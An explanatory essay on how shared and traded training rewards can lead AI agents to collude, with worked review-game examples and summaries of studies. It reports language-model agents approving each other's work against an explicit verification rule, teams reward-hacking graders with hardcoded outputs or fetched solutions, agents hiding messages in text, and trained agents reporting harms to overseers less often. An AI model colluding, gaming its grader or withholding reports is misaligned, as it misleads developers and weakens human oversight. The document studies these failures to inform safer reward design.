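# How shared and trading rewards can teach AI agents to collude, and what to train on instead

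## Training objectives, cooperation and collusion

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several AI systems, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may be players in a game, programs that set prices, or language models that divide up a job such as writing and reviewing software. The developer, meaning the person or organisation that trains the agents and whose aims they should serve, decides what to reward each agent for. Depending on that choice, the agents can learn to work together on the developer's behalf or to collude, which means working together for their own reward at the expense of the developer or someone outside the group.

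### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard model. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, and the agent picks an action *a* with probability π(*a*|*s*). The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Reinforcement learning is any method that changes the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Policy-gradient methods, a common family, estimate how much reward tends to follow each action and adjust the policy's parameters to make higher-reward actions more likely. In a language model, the parameters are the network's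 weights, and an action may be a message, a piece of code or a call to a tool.

The update works on the number alone. What the developer wants, the intended objective, affects training only so far as the grader captures it in the recorded score, which is the quantity that training actually rewards. (Some developers write the training objective as a loss to lower instead of a reward to raise. Only the sign differs.)

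In a group of N agents, the reward for agent *i*, Rᵢ(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*_N), depends on what all of them do. How good a policy is therefore depends on the other agents' policies. For example, driving on the left works well if everyone else does it. Because the other agents are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing, a difficulty that Du and colleagues call non-stationarity.

An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its own expected reward by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Self-interested learning can naturally settle at an equilibrium, even a bad one.

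*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two agents' rewards lead them to the worst outcome for people. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its half of a service. People care only about the quality of the weaker half, *q*. Each agent receives *q*, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each receives 9. An agent that drops to 6 receives 10, its partner's best reply is 5, and so on until both choose 0 and receive 2. This is the only equilibrium, and ordinary learning algorithms would converge to it, even though each agent's reward is always within 4 points of *q*.

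Repeating a game can make cooperation stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector receives 4 and leaves its partner with 0. In a single round, each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if the game goes on indefinitely and each agent responds to a first defection by defecting forever, an agent that defects gets 4 once and then 1 per round, instead of 3 every round. It gains nothing by defecting if the discount factor γ is at least 1/3. The same incentives can sustain a price cartel, whose customers pay higher prices but have no move in the game.

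### Three ways of paying a group

A shared reward gives the same number, in full, to every agent:

R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N = R

A shared reward is also called a team reward or a cooperative loss. It removes any conflict of interest within the group, but it makes learning somewhat harder, because when one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, you can't tell from a single number which of them earned it.

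A traded reward starts from individual rewards and lets agents pay, promise or share them out. If tⱼᵢ is what agent *j* pays agent *i*, then agent *i* ends up with

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ (tⱼᵢ − tᵢⱼ)

The payments cancel across the group. Trading therefore moves reward between agents, and the total changes only through the behaviour that the payments buy.

An own-profit reward leaves each agent with what it makes in a market:

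Rᵢ = (income from agent *i*'s sales) − (agent *i*'s spending)

Pricing algorithms may learn to collude even when they don't share rewards or pay one another. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Mibuari and colleagues, 2022) describes the worry that they learn collusive prices "through nothing more than profit feedback".

### The review game

A small example helps compare these objectives. A producer agent submits an item of work, and a reviewer agent accepts or rejects it. An item is good with probability 0.6. Accepting it adds 10 to the recorded score whether it is good or not, because the grader counts acceptances. An accepted item is worth +10 to the developer if it is good and −20 if it is bad. A rejected item counts as 0 in both the recorded score and the developer's value. The reviewer can check an item before deciding, which takes it 3 units of effort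 and always reveals whether the item is good. The developer's value subtracts this effort, but the recorded score does not.

| Reviewer's conduct | Recorded score per item | Developer's value per item |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then accept only good items | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 |
| Accept everything unchecked | 10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Reject everything unchecked | 0 | 0 |

Blind acceptance gets the highest recorded score but is worth the least to the developer. The same mismatch can arise with any grader that counts merged code changes, closed tickets or approved reports. The developer's ranking depends on the share of items that are good. If more than two-thirds were good, blind acceptance would have some value to the developer, and above 85 per cent it would be worth more than checking.

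### What counts as collusion

Cooperation between agents is sometimes unwanted. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that firms should compete on price and that some approaches to AI safety rely on AI systems competing. Unwanted cooperation is commonly called collusion, but the term has no agreed definition.

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a formal definition of collusion that later papers restate and dispute. It compares two joint policies, a baseline π and an alternative π′. π′ is weakly collusive if at least two agents, the colluders, each have a higher expected return under π′ than under π, and at least one other agent, the victim, has a lower one. If there are several victims, each must have a lower expected return. π′ is strongly collusive if, in addition, both π and π′ are equilibria.

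*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applied the weak version to a bluffing card game with four language-model players. A player lays cards face down and claims that they match a target card, and only the next player may challenge the claim. When two of the players had accepted a private channel, their rate of challenging fell from 0.976 to 0.307, largely because partners agreed to let each other's bluffs pass. In the case the paper reports, the colluders' mean reward per game rose from 10.33 to 31.80, and that of the other two players fell from 3.89 to 3.06. Both inequalities hold even though the victims lost less than a point each, because the definition sets no minimum harm. Zeng and Rudzicz did not test strong collusion, arguing that language models need not play equilibria.

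The definition counts only players with returns of their own as victims, which is a problem for a developer choosing a training objective. Under a shared reward, no agent can gain while another loses, so a group that shares one reward can never collude in this sense, whatever it does to the people it works for. Adding the developer as a player who has no moves and whose return is the intended objective fixes this. In the review game, going from checking to blind acceptance then takes both agents from 6 to 10 and the developer from 3 to −2, which is weak collusion. It is still not strong collusion, because checking was never an equilibrium under a shared recorded score. The reviewer could raise both agents' reward by dropping it. The label "strong" therefore cannot apply under objectives that make honest reviewing unstable from the start.

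Other definitions require secrecy. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the designer's rules and benefits the colluding agents at others' expense. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) concerns a narrower case, in which agents communicate without other agents being able to detect it. Secrecy is worth looking for, since agents weaker than their overseers will often need it. But it is neither sufficient nor necessary for collusion, as readers of *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, showed with two examples. Friends who plan a surprise party do so in secret, and nobody calls it collusion. The OpenAI agents that attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026 seldom tried to hide from humans, yet people readily called that collusion.

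Intent is even harder to establish in a trained system, and the harm does not depend on it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports research in which agents came to hide messages in ordinary text without being specifically rewarded for it, and even when instructed not to. Optimising for a badly specified objective may be enough to produce this behaviour if hidden messages happen to improve the score.

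Foxabbott and colleagues dropped intent from their definition for much this reason. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, think that defining gains and losses through utility lets it back in. They argue that language models may have no coherent utility, and that in the Hugging Face incident the harm fell on a company outside the game, not on any agent. They also object that the definition leaves out communication. Under their own working definition, a group is colluding if its members have communicated, directly or by observing each other's past actions, and all take an action that an outside party has classed as harmful. They test this definition on a benchmark called NARCBench. They would have liked to require that the communication caused the action, but checking this means rerunning events without the message, which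 is often impossible.

The point about outsiders is right. The objection to utility is weaker here, because a developer who trains agents knows what reward each one collected, whatever the agents may be said to want. Requiring communication is riskier. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI (2026)* describes both explicit collusion, through meetings or messages, and tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other's moves. A communication requirement that counts observing past actions covers the tacit form. It may miss agents that trained together and bring well-matched habits to a new task, because they don't need to exchange anything.

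Some definitions of collusion don't require the colluders to gain anything. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines it as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, describe a coalition coordinating to steer a system away from its intended objective, and they measure the effect as regret, the gap between the value achieved and the best available. This measure is useful for an audit, but low achieved value can have many causes other than collusion, including agents that are bad at their jobs.

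From here on, collusion means coordination that benefits a set of agents, as measured by their own rewards, at the expense of the intended objective or of outsiders. Both the gain and the loss are relative to a baseline, which is what the same agents would do or score if they did not collude. Tacit collusion is collusion without a message or an agreement.

The reference to the intended objective resolves a puzzle in the LessWrong post. Suppose a monitor catches an AI agent hacking a data centre and reports it to a human, who shuts the agent down. The monitor and the human gain and the hacker loses, so a test of gains and losses alone would count this as collusion against the hacker. It is not collusion against the developer, which is what matters here. Judging collusion against an intended objective does make it relative to somebody's aims, much as the post argues. The words "or of outsiders"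 are there because the developer's own aims may be the problem. For example, a seller may be delighted that its pricing agents keep prices high in step with a rival's, even though its customers are worse off.

Coordination is harmless if the agents gain and nobody loses, and it is intended cooperation where it serves the intended objective. For example, if a producer attaches notes that reduce the cost of a check from 3 to 1, the recorded score stays at 6 and the developer's value rises from 3 to 5.

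Incompetent agents cause a loss without gaining from it. A reviewer that runs checks, misreads them and effectively accepts half the items at random has a recorded score of 5 and a developer's value of −4, both below the baseline. The two service agents that undercut each other down to quality 0 also fail the test, because they ruin themselves along with the service. Laziness may benefit the agent that saves the effort, but a reviewer that rejects everything to avoid checking lowers the recorded score from 6 to 0, which hurts any partner that depends on that score.

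Collusion is hardest to distinguish from a single agent gaming its score. If only the reviewer earns the recorded score, blind acceptance benefits one agent, not a group. Under a shared reward, the producer gains too, and the payoffs, 10 and −2, are the same as in collusion. The difference is then whether each agent behaves as it does because of how the other behaves. A reviewer that would accept any agent's work without checking it is gaming the grader by itself. If it checks other agents' items but accepts its partner's unchecked, or if the producer has stopped taking care because it has learned that the reviewer never sends work back, the two are colluding.

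## Why a shared reward can fail

A shared reward suits a group that has to divide up a job. If every agent receives the same reward, an agent loses nothing by giving its best idea to a teammate or by writing tests while another agent writes the program. The developer also has to define only one score and doesn't need to work out how much each agent contributed.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to work in teams this way. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which run on the same weights and share files and a message board. The team's reward is mainly the total that its agents earn before a time limit, and the training does not estimate how much each agent contributed to that total. Over 200 training steps, the teams learned to divide their work differently. In software-building tasks, the share of opening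 plans that gave each agent its own component fell from 71 to 36 per cent, while the share with one main builder supported by testers and reviewers rose from 22 to 49 per cent. The share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent.

The trained teams often did better than the same model working alone. With eight hires, the model scored 39.0 per cent on a benchmark of olympiad-style proofs, against 23.8 per cent alone. Most of the gain came from writing more text. A single agent that had to write as much as the whole team scored 38.8 per cent, but needed an estimated 132 minutes per problem, compared with the team's 48. On one of the coding benchmarks, teams did worse than single agents. The results show that a shared reward can work, but Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison team on separate rewards, so they can't show that it works better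 than the alternatives.

The failures below can happen even if every agent works hard. This makes them different from free-riding, the usual complaint about shared rewards, where an agent relies on its teammates to do the work.

### How one exploit pays every agent

Methods for training language models often have the model attempt the same task several times, then make it more likely to repeat the choices from attempts that earned above-average rewards. Zarov and colleagues apply the team's result to everything its agents wrote during the attempt.

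Suppose one agent in such a team finds that the grader gives points to a program that prints "error" whatever its input, and this exploit lifts the team's score above the average. Training then makes everything the team did in that attempt more likely, including the exploit, the message that shared it, the reviewer's approval and the silence of an agent that noticed it. If a teammate removes or reports the exploit in another attempt, the team loses the points, and that teammate loses as much reward as the agent that found the exploit. Training then makes agents less likely to remove or report it. All of this can happen without any agent intending it.

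In the review game, let *c* be the probability that the reviewer checks an item. Checking earns a recorded score of 6 and blind acceptance earns 10, and both agents receive that score in full. Their expected reward and the developer's expected value are therefore

Shared reward = 6*c* + 10(1 − *c*) = 10 − 4*c*

Developer's value = 3*c* − 2(1 − *c*) = 5*c* − 2

Each 0.1 increase in checking (*c*) lowers each agent's reward by 0.4 and raises the developer's payoff by 0.5. Training therefore pushes *c* towards 0, where the agents receive 10 and the developer gets −2. Subtracting the effort of checking from the agents' reward makes this worse, because it lowers the reward for checking to 3 and leaves the reward for blind acceptance at 10. The reward for checking would then equal its value to the developer, but the reward for blind acceptance would still be 12 higher than its value to the developer.

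The producer's behaviour may then change too. Let *g* be the share of its items that are good. If the reviewer checks items, the shared reward is 10*g*, so the producer gains by taking care. If the reviewer accepts everything, the reward is 10 whatever *g* is. Training will then favour carelessness if care takes time the producer could spend on more items. The developer's value per item under blind acceptance is 30*g* − 20, which falls from −2 to −8 if *g* drops from 0.6 to 0.4. The recorded score stays at 10, so the developer has no warning.

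Suppose the producer knows which of its items are bad and can mark them, so that the reviewer can reject them without checking. If the producer marks them, the developer gets 6 per item, more than from any other behavior in the game. But the shared reward falls from 10 to 6, so both agents earn more if the producer leaves the bad items unmarked.

All of this happens because the recorded score differs from the intended objective. If the agents shared the developer's actual value, each would earn 6 for marking bad items, 3 for checking and −2 for blind acceptance, and sharing would be an excellent choice. Zarov and colleagues describe a mathematics task in which a grader marked proofs. A critic agent found a counterexample to a step in a teammate's proof, and the team submitted another agent's proof and received full marks. A shared reward encourages agents to expose each other's errors if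 those errors lower the team's score, but otherwise discourages it.

### Paired agents that approved each other's work

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) put language models in a setting much like the review game. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) reused that environment, reprinted its main prompts and rescored the published records.

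Two copies of the same model work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent has its own task, which may be analysing code, extracting records or searching data. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. Afterwards they see their reward, learn whether their verdicts were right, and write private reflections that stay in their memory for later episodes.

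An agent must reject unless it has received its partner's complete raw log, which records every tool call. But the agents have five rounds of messages of at most 200 characters each, or about 1,000 characters in all, while the logs averaged 5,289 characters, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The log never fits, so the rule always requires rejection.

The reward pays both agents for accurate verdicts:

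R = 10 × (1[*v*_A = *y*_B] + 1[*v*_B = *y*_A])

Here *v*_A is agent A's verdict, *y*_B is whether B's work was correct, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The prompt tells the agents to maximise their total reward "while complying with the current verdict policy".

These two instructions conflict. If the partner's work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it unseen earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). In Luo and colleagues' runs with Qwen3.6-27B, *p* was 0.87, so a pair that always accepts can expect about 17.4 points per episode, while a pair that follows the rule can expect about 2.6.

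In 93.6 per cent of runs across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once. Rzeczpospolita reports that they did so in 66 per cent of all episodes, and that this became the norm in 79 per cent of cases. The table gives Luo and colleagues' figures for each model on ten of the 50 task sequences. A run counts as settled if, starting somewhere in the first six episodes, both agents accepted in every remaining episode with at most one exception.

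| Model | Episodes in which both accepted (%) | Runs with any such episode (%) | Settled runs (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85 | 100 | 100 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83 | 100 | 100 | 88.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82 | 100 | 90 | 91.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72 | 100 | 90 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68 | 100 | 90 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56 | 90 | 60 | 82.0 |
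| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 100 | 60 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 90 | 70 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 | 40 | 10 | 86.0 |

Each row covers only ten runs, so small differences mean little. Still, being good at the tasks didn't stop a model from colluding. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and colluded in 82 per cent of episodes.

Rzeczpospolita describes three routes to collusion. Some pairs negotiated openly, agreeing in the chat that they would both accept because the log would not fit. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 90 per cent of its attempts. In other pairs, one agent accepted first and collected the reward, and its partner then relaxed its standards. This was the typical pattern for GPT-5.6 Luna (62.5 per cent). Claude Opus 4.6 mostly colluded without any agreement (68 per cent), as both agents separately concluded that they could ignore the rule. This last route may not be collusion.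 If each agent would have accepted regardless of what its partner did, the two reviewers were gaming the same score independently.

The private reflections show how the change happened. Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a reflection that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8 per cent of the time after such a reflection, and 11.4 per cent after other reflections. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2 per cent and zero.

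According to Rzeczpospolita, when Shi, Zhang and Yang instead rewarded agents for accepting work whether or not it was correct, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 per cent to zero. (The table shows 85 per cent for this model because it covers fewer sequences.) This is surprising, since accepting now earned the reward even more reliably. The newspaper's explanation is that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it by the larger aim of judging the work correctly. Alternatively, a reward for approval alone may have looked suspicious enough to make the model careful.

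### What the experiment can and can't establish

Shi, Zhang and Yang described the reward in the prompt and did not train the models' weights. The agents could learn only from the feedback in their memory, and Rzeczpospolita reports that deleting the memory removed the collusion entirely. The experiment shows that existing models will act on a joint reward when the prompt describes it. It can't show how strongly training on that reward would change a model, or whether the trained model would also collude in new tasks with an empty memory.

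A prompted model can refuse the changed reward for bare approval. But training on that reward will make agents more likely to accept it, as long as they sometimes do so already.

The design also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. An agent's own verdict earns 10*p* or 10(1 − *p*) whether or not its partner is also rewarded for it, so an agent working for itself would have the same reason to accept. Sharing adds a reason to care about the partner's verdict, which makes proposing a deal worthwhile and may explain the open negotiations, but the agents that separately gave up on the rule didn't need that reason. Rewarding each agent only for its own verdict would show how much sharing matters.

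It is also unclear whether the agents did anything wrong, since the rule was impossible to satisfy and the partner's work was usually correct. When 87 per cent of items are good, blind acceptance in the review game is worth 6.1 to the developer, checking is worth 5.7, and rejecting everything is worth nothing. Shi, Zhang and Yang's rule in effect required rejecting everything, so a developer who cared only about outcomes might prefer the agents that broke it. The behaviour is collusion only if the developer wanted the rule followed, perhaps because it needs a check that still works when an agent submits something harmful.

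*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) calls accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to a rule that no one could follow. When pairs that had begun to collude were allowed to send complete logs, they accepted faulty work planted by Cahyono in only 2 of 135 cases. But when told that rewards had stopped, pairs from three models still accepted each other's unverified work in 56, 100 and 97 per cent of episodes. Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, which is good evidence that the reward started the behaviour. These were also prompted models, and wiping both agents' memory ended the collusion in every case.

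Luo and colleagues did train weights in this environment, but with a different reward that penalised any acceptance without the log, even if the work was correct. The agents still saw the original joint reward in their prompts and were still told that their rejections were wrong. After training, collusion on new task sequences fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent of episodes, with no detectable change in how many tasks the agents solved. The reward used in training mattered much more here than the one described in the prompt. Training on the joint reward would probably have pushed the agents towards collusion, as Luo and colleagues argue, but they did not test this.

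They also work out why a penalty for accepting bad work is an unreliable fix. Suppose acceptance earns 1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it isn't, while rejection earns −1 and 1 respectively. Accepting unseen work then pays better than rejecting it whenever

λ < (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*)

The penalty λ has to exceed about 11 at *p* = 0.87 and 36 at *p* = 0.95. A penalty that deters today's agents may therefore be too small for more capable ones, because their unseen work is more often correct.

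### Gaming by teams in training

Zarov and colleagues show what happens to their teams' scores when training changes the weights. They trained on 147 environments and audited the environments throughout training, which led to 305 fixes in 114 of their code repositories.

Some exploits were crude. In a task to build a WebAssembly interpreter, a program that printed "error" for every input scored 75 per cent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score. A Redis database server meant to be written in Rust just started a Python server. Other exploits took more work. One agent building a C compiler ran an existing compiler over the public test programs and stored the answers in a table. This scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289.

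When one shortcut was closed, the agents often found another. In one set of coding tasks, agents could find the solution in the project's version history. After Zarov and colleagues removed that history, agents in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit fetched the project or the solution from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others, so training would have strongly favoured this behaviour.

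In a team session, every agent received the reward for such an exploit. This is limited evidence of joint gaming, because the audit sorts exploits by how they worked and doesn't establish whether teammates passed them on, helped with them or kept quiet about them. The audit does show that teams sharing a reward will exploit a bad grader, as the review game predicts, but it doesn't show that sharing makes them do it more often. Single agents game scores too, and although a fifth of the training attempts used a single agent, no separate run trained only single agents for comparison.

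A fair comparison of teams and single agents has to describe the scoring to both in the same words. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers gave prompted agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Agents working alone cheated in 7 per cent of cases, and agents in teams of 4 or 16 cheated in 33 per cent of cases in the first round. The researchers found that the gap came from one sentence, given only to the teams, which said that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. When they told lone agents the same thing and gave them an empty record of teammates' work, the agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

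### Benefits that outsiders pay for

A shared reward can do harm even when the score measures the group's success perfectly. An action that gives the group a benefit *b* and does harm *h* to someone outside it raises the reward whenever *b* is positive, however large *h* is.

In a simple example, two sellers use pricing agents whose shared reward is the sellers' joint profit. Each unit costs 2 to make, and customers buy 10 − *P* units at price *P*. If the sellers compete until the price falls to cost, they make no profit. Their joint profit is (*P* − 2)(10 − *P*), which peaks at 16 when the price is 6. At that price, customers' surplus (what the goods are worth to them beyond what they pay) is 8 instead of 32, so customers lose 24 while the sellers gain 16. Agents with separate rewards would need some way to stop each other from undercutting this cartel price, but agents that share one reward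 earn the most by charging it.

Zarov and colleagues tested how their model treated outsiders as training went on. In one game, agents on two teams could keep tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team, or put them in a pool that benefited all eight players. Spending against the other team fell from 56 per cent at training step 50 to about 2 per cent, then rose to 10 to 12 per cent by the end. So training on a shared reward did not make the agents more hostile to a rival group, but it did not make them generous either, as the common pool never received more than 1 per cent.

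The trend was worse for human overseers, who are also outsiders. In a scenario where agents could take control from a human committee, every run at step 50 included at least one report to an independent inspector. From step 100 onwards, at most 7 per cent of runs included a report to the inspector or an appeal to the committee. In a scenario modelled on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, the share of runs with a report to the evaluation team fell from 77 per cent to zero. In a third scenario, about a doctored safety report, the share of runs with a report to the regulator fell from 68 per cent to below 40 per cent, recovered fully by step 190, and was 53 per cent at step 200.

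None of the agents took control from the committee or joined the attack, and at least 99 per cent refused to sign the false report. But they told people about the harm less often. Zarov and colleagues suggest that this is because nothing in training rewarded reporting to anyone outside the team. That fits the mechanism above, since a report takes time and earns the team nothing. However, their experiments don't isolate the cause, and training a single agent on the same tasks might have had the same effect. The recovery in the third scenario is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared reward steadily reduces reporting.

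### Helping agents that should be left alone

Developers may use the same weights for more than one job. A model that learned to work in a team might later review another agent's code, bid against it in an auction or monitor it for misconduct. In those jobs, the developer may not want the model to help the other agent.

Training on a shared reward gives an agent little reason to tell these situations apart. Every agent it worked with was a teammate whose success raised its own reward, so successful help was always rewarded. The share of Zarov and colleagues' teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 per cent to nearly 60 per cent over training. If the model has learned to help any agent that asks, rather than only agents on its team, it may do so during an audit too. Agents that trained together may also share private conventions that an overseer can't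 read.

Whether this happens in practice is much less clear. Zarov and colleagues tested their model on several standard cooperation games, and it did not become generally cooperative. In a game where each player could contribute to a common fund, contributions began at about half of what the players had, rose to 81 per cent at step 100, fell to 31 per cent by step 150, and ended at about half again. In the stag hunt, players can take a safe 4 tokens or try for a larger prize that they win only if at least six of the eight choose it. The share that tried for the larger prize fell from 98 to 56 per cent, and the agents increasingly explained that they couldn't rely on the others. The model also resisted agents that pressed it to join the simulated cyberattack.

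These results are evidence against the idea that a shared reward makes agents help everyone. They are weaker evidence about reviewing, because cooperation in these games was good for the whole group and the agents had no duty to stay independent. A better test would have the model review faulty work from a stranger and from an agent it recognises as a former teammate, before and after it trains on a shared reward. If training makes it more lenient only towards the teammate, the habit of helping teammates has carried over to reviewing.

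## Why letting agents trade rewards can fail

If each agent has its own reward, it has no reason to consider how its actions affect the others. In the review game, for example, the producer can write notes that reduce the reviewer's effort from 3 to 1. If the notes take 1 unit of effort to write, they save 1 unit overall, but the producer won't write them because only the reviewer benefits. If the reviewer can give the producer 1.5 units of reward for the notes, both end up half a unit better off. Trading therefore gives the producer a reason to take the reviewer's effort into account.

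Payments can also make an agent take into account the harm it does to others. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) simulates an ambulance approaching a merge behind several slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 points for every time step it is delayed, while each car loses 1. Cars that maximize only their own reward won't make way, but the ambulance can pay them to let it go first.

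A developer might prefer reward trading to a shared reward because each agent still has its own reward and learns for itself which kinds of help are worth trading some of that reward for.

### Mixing, gifts and contracts

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, let agents hand shares of their losses to one another. If agent *j* gives agent *i* a share Aⱼᵢ of its loss fⱼ, agent *i* trains on

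fᵢᴬ = Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ fⱼ, where Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ = 1 for every *j*

No share is negative and each agent's shares add up to 1, so the total loss stays the same. In terms of rewards, agent *j* gives agent *i* the amount AⱼᵢRⱼ. If all *n* agents give everyone an equal share, 1/*n*, each trains on the group's average reward, which is a shared reward divided by *n*.

The agents learn these shares as they go. Gemp and colleagues want to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss possible. Calculating this ratio is usually impractical, so each agent uses a local estimate that depends on whether its own mixed loss is rising. The agent keeps its current shares while that loss falls and changes them if it rises. At the start, each agent keeps 99 per cent of its own loss.

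One test of the method used a traffic problem with four drivers and two routes. Each route has one road that takes 45 minutes and one that takes 10 minutes for every driver on it. If two drivers take each route, everyone arrives in 65 minutes. A shortcut is then added between the two roads that slow with traffic. Each driver saves time by taking it, whatever the others do, but when all four take it the trip lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Selfish agents settled at 80 minutes, about 1.23 times the optimum of 65, a ratio called the price of anarchy. Agents that could mix their losses came close to the optimum on average.

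Another design lets agents learn to give rewards. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second neural network that chooses its gifts. Agent *j* trains on

rⱼ = (reward from the environment) + Σᵢ gᵢⱼ

where the gift gᵢⱼ depends on what agent *i* observes and on what the other agents do. After the others have learned from its gifts, agent *i* sees how they now behave and adjusts its gifts to raise

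(its own reward from the environment) − α × (the gifts it gave)

where α sets how heavily the gifts count as a cost. The delay matters because a gift mostly affects what the recipient does in later episodes, and ordinary reinforcement learning counts only the reward within an episode.

In one game, an agent has to pull a lever, which lowers its reward by 1, before another agent can leave through a door and collect 10. Ordinary agents ended with a negative total reward. Pairs that learned to give each other rewards came close to the best possible total of 9, and groups of three, which needed two agents at the lever, came close to 8.

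Yang and colleagues' results on a harder game, Cleanup, are less convincing. Agents in Cleanup eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Yang and colleagues reported that ordinary agents fell well short of the best total in a simplified version of the game. But the longer version of *D3C* (2020), by Gemp's group, reports that ordinary agents did well in that same version, so results from it can't show that the gifts were necessary.

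A gift of reward doesn't commit anyone to anything. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that adding the option to give doesn't, by itself, change a game's equilibria. They use binding contracts instead. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, which can depend on the state and on everyone's actions. Any agent can veto the rule. If none does, the environment makes the transfers automatically.

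A Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates this. Each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and its partner loses 3. A contract then requires any defector to pay the other agent 1.5. If only one defects, each now loses 1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. Both agents accept the contract because it reduces their losses from 2 to 1.

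They also prove that if the agents can observe everything, and a single agent proposes the contract from a sufficiently rich set, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward, Σᵢ Rᵢ. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats. The proposer keeps the whole gain from the contract, and the other agents do only as well as they would have without one.

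### A bargain against the developer

The total in this theorem includes only the agents' rewards, and the developer has no veto. So the same result that implies cooperation also implies that the agents will agree to anything that gives them enough reward, however much it harms the developer.

Suppose the developer of the review game audits a fraction *q* of accepted items, and the reviewer loses *P* for each bad item an audit finds. The producer earns 10 per accepted item and keeps the 10 even if an audit finds the item bad. The reviewer earns nothing for accepting items and bears the effort of reviewing them. It may reject only items it has found to be bad, because otherwise it could avoid both the effort and the penalty by rejecting everything.

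A reviewer acting alone weighs 3 units of effort against an expected penalty of 0.4*qP*, since 40 per cent of items are bad. It checks if

0.4*qP* ≥ 3, or *qP* ≥ 7.5

If the producer can pay the reviewer, what matters is the total they can divide. Checking earns them 6 − 3 = 3 together, and blind acceptance earns them 10 − 0.4*qP*. They choose checking only if

3 ≥ 10 − 0.4*qP*, or *qP* ≥ 17.5

With a penalty of 50, the developer would have to audit 35 per cent of accepted items instead of 15 per cent. Suppose it audits 25 per cent, so that *qP* is 12.5. The reviewer would rather check, because it loses 3 by checking and 5 by accepting without checking. But the producer can offer it 3 for every item it accepts unchecked, which reduces the loss from not checking to 2.

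| Outcome per item | Producer | Reviewer | Both agents | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer checks | 6 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reviewer accepts blindly, no payment | 10 | −5 | 5 | −2 |
| Reviewer accepts blindly for a payment of 3 | 7 | −2 | 5 | −2 |

Each agent gains 1 from the deal and the developer loses 5. Any payment between 2 and 4 would leave both agents at least as well off as without the deal. They could also use payments to buy and sell notes, but checking with notes would earn them only 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 together, so they do better by accepting blindly.

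A shared reward leads to the same threshold. If both agents receive the acceptance score minus the effort and penalties, each compares 3 for checking with 10 − 0.4*qP* for blind acceptance, and checks only if *qP* is at least 17.5. If the shared reward leaves out effort, the threshold falls to 10, but a reviewer acting alone would then check under any penalty. Agents that trade successfully maximise their total reward, which agents with a shared reward do from the start. A shared reward is arguably more dangerous here, because traders still have to find a deal, agree on its terms and stick to it.

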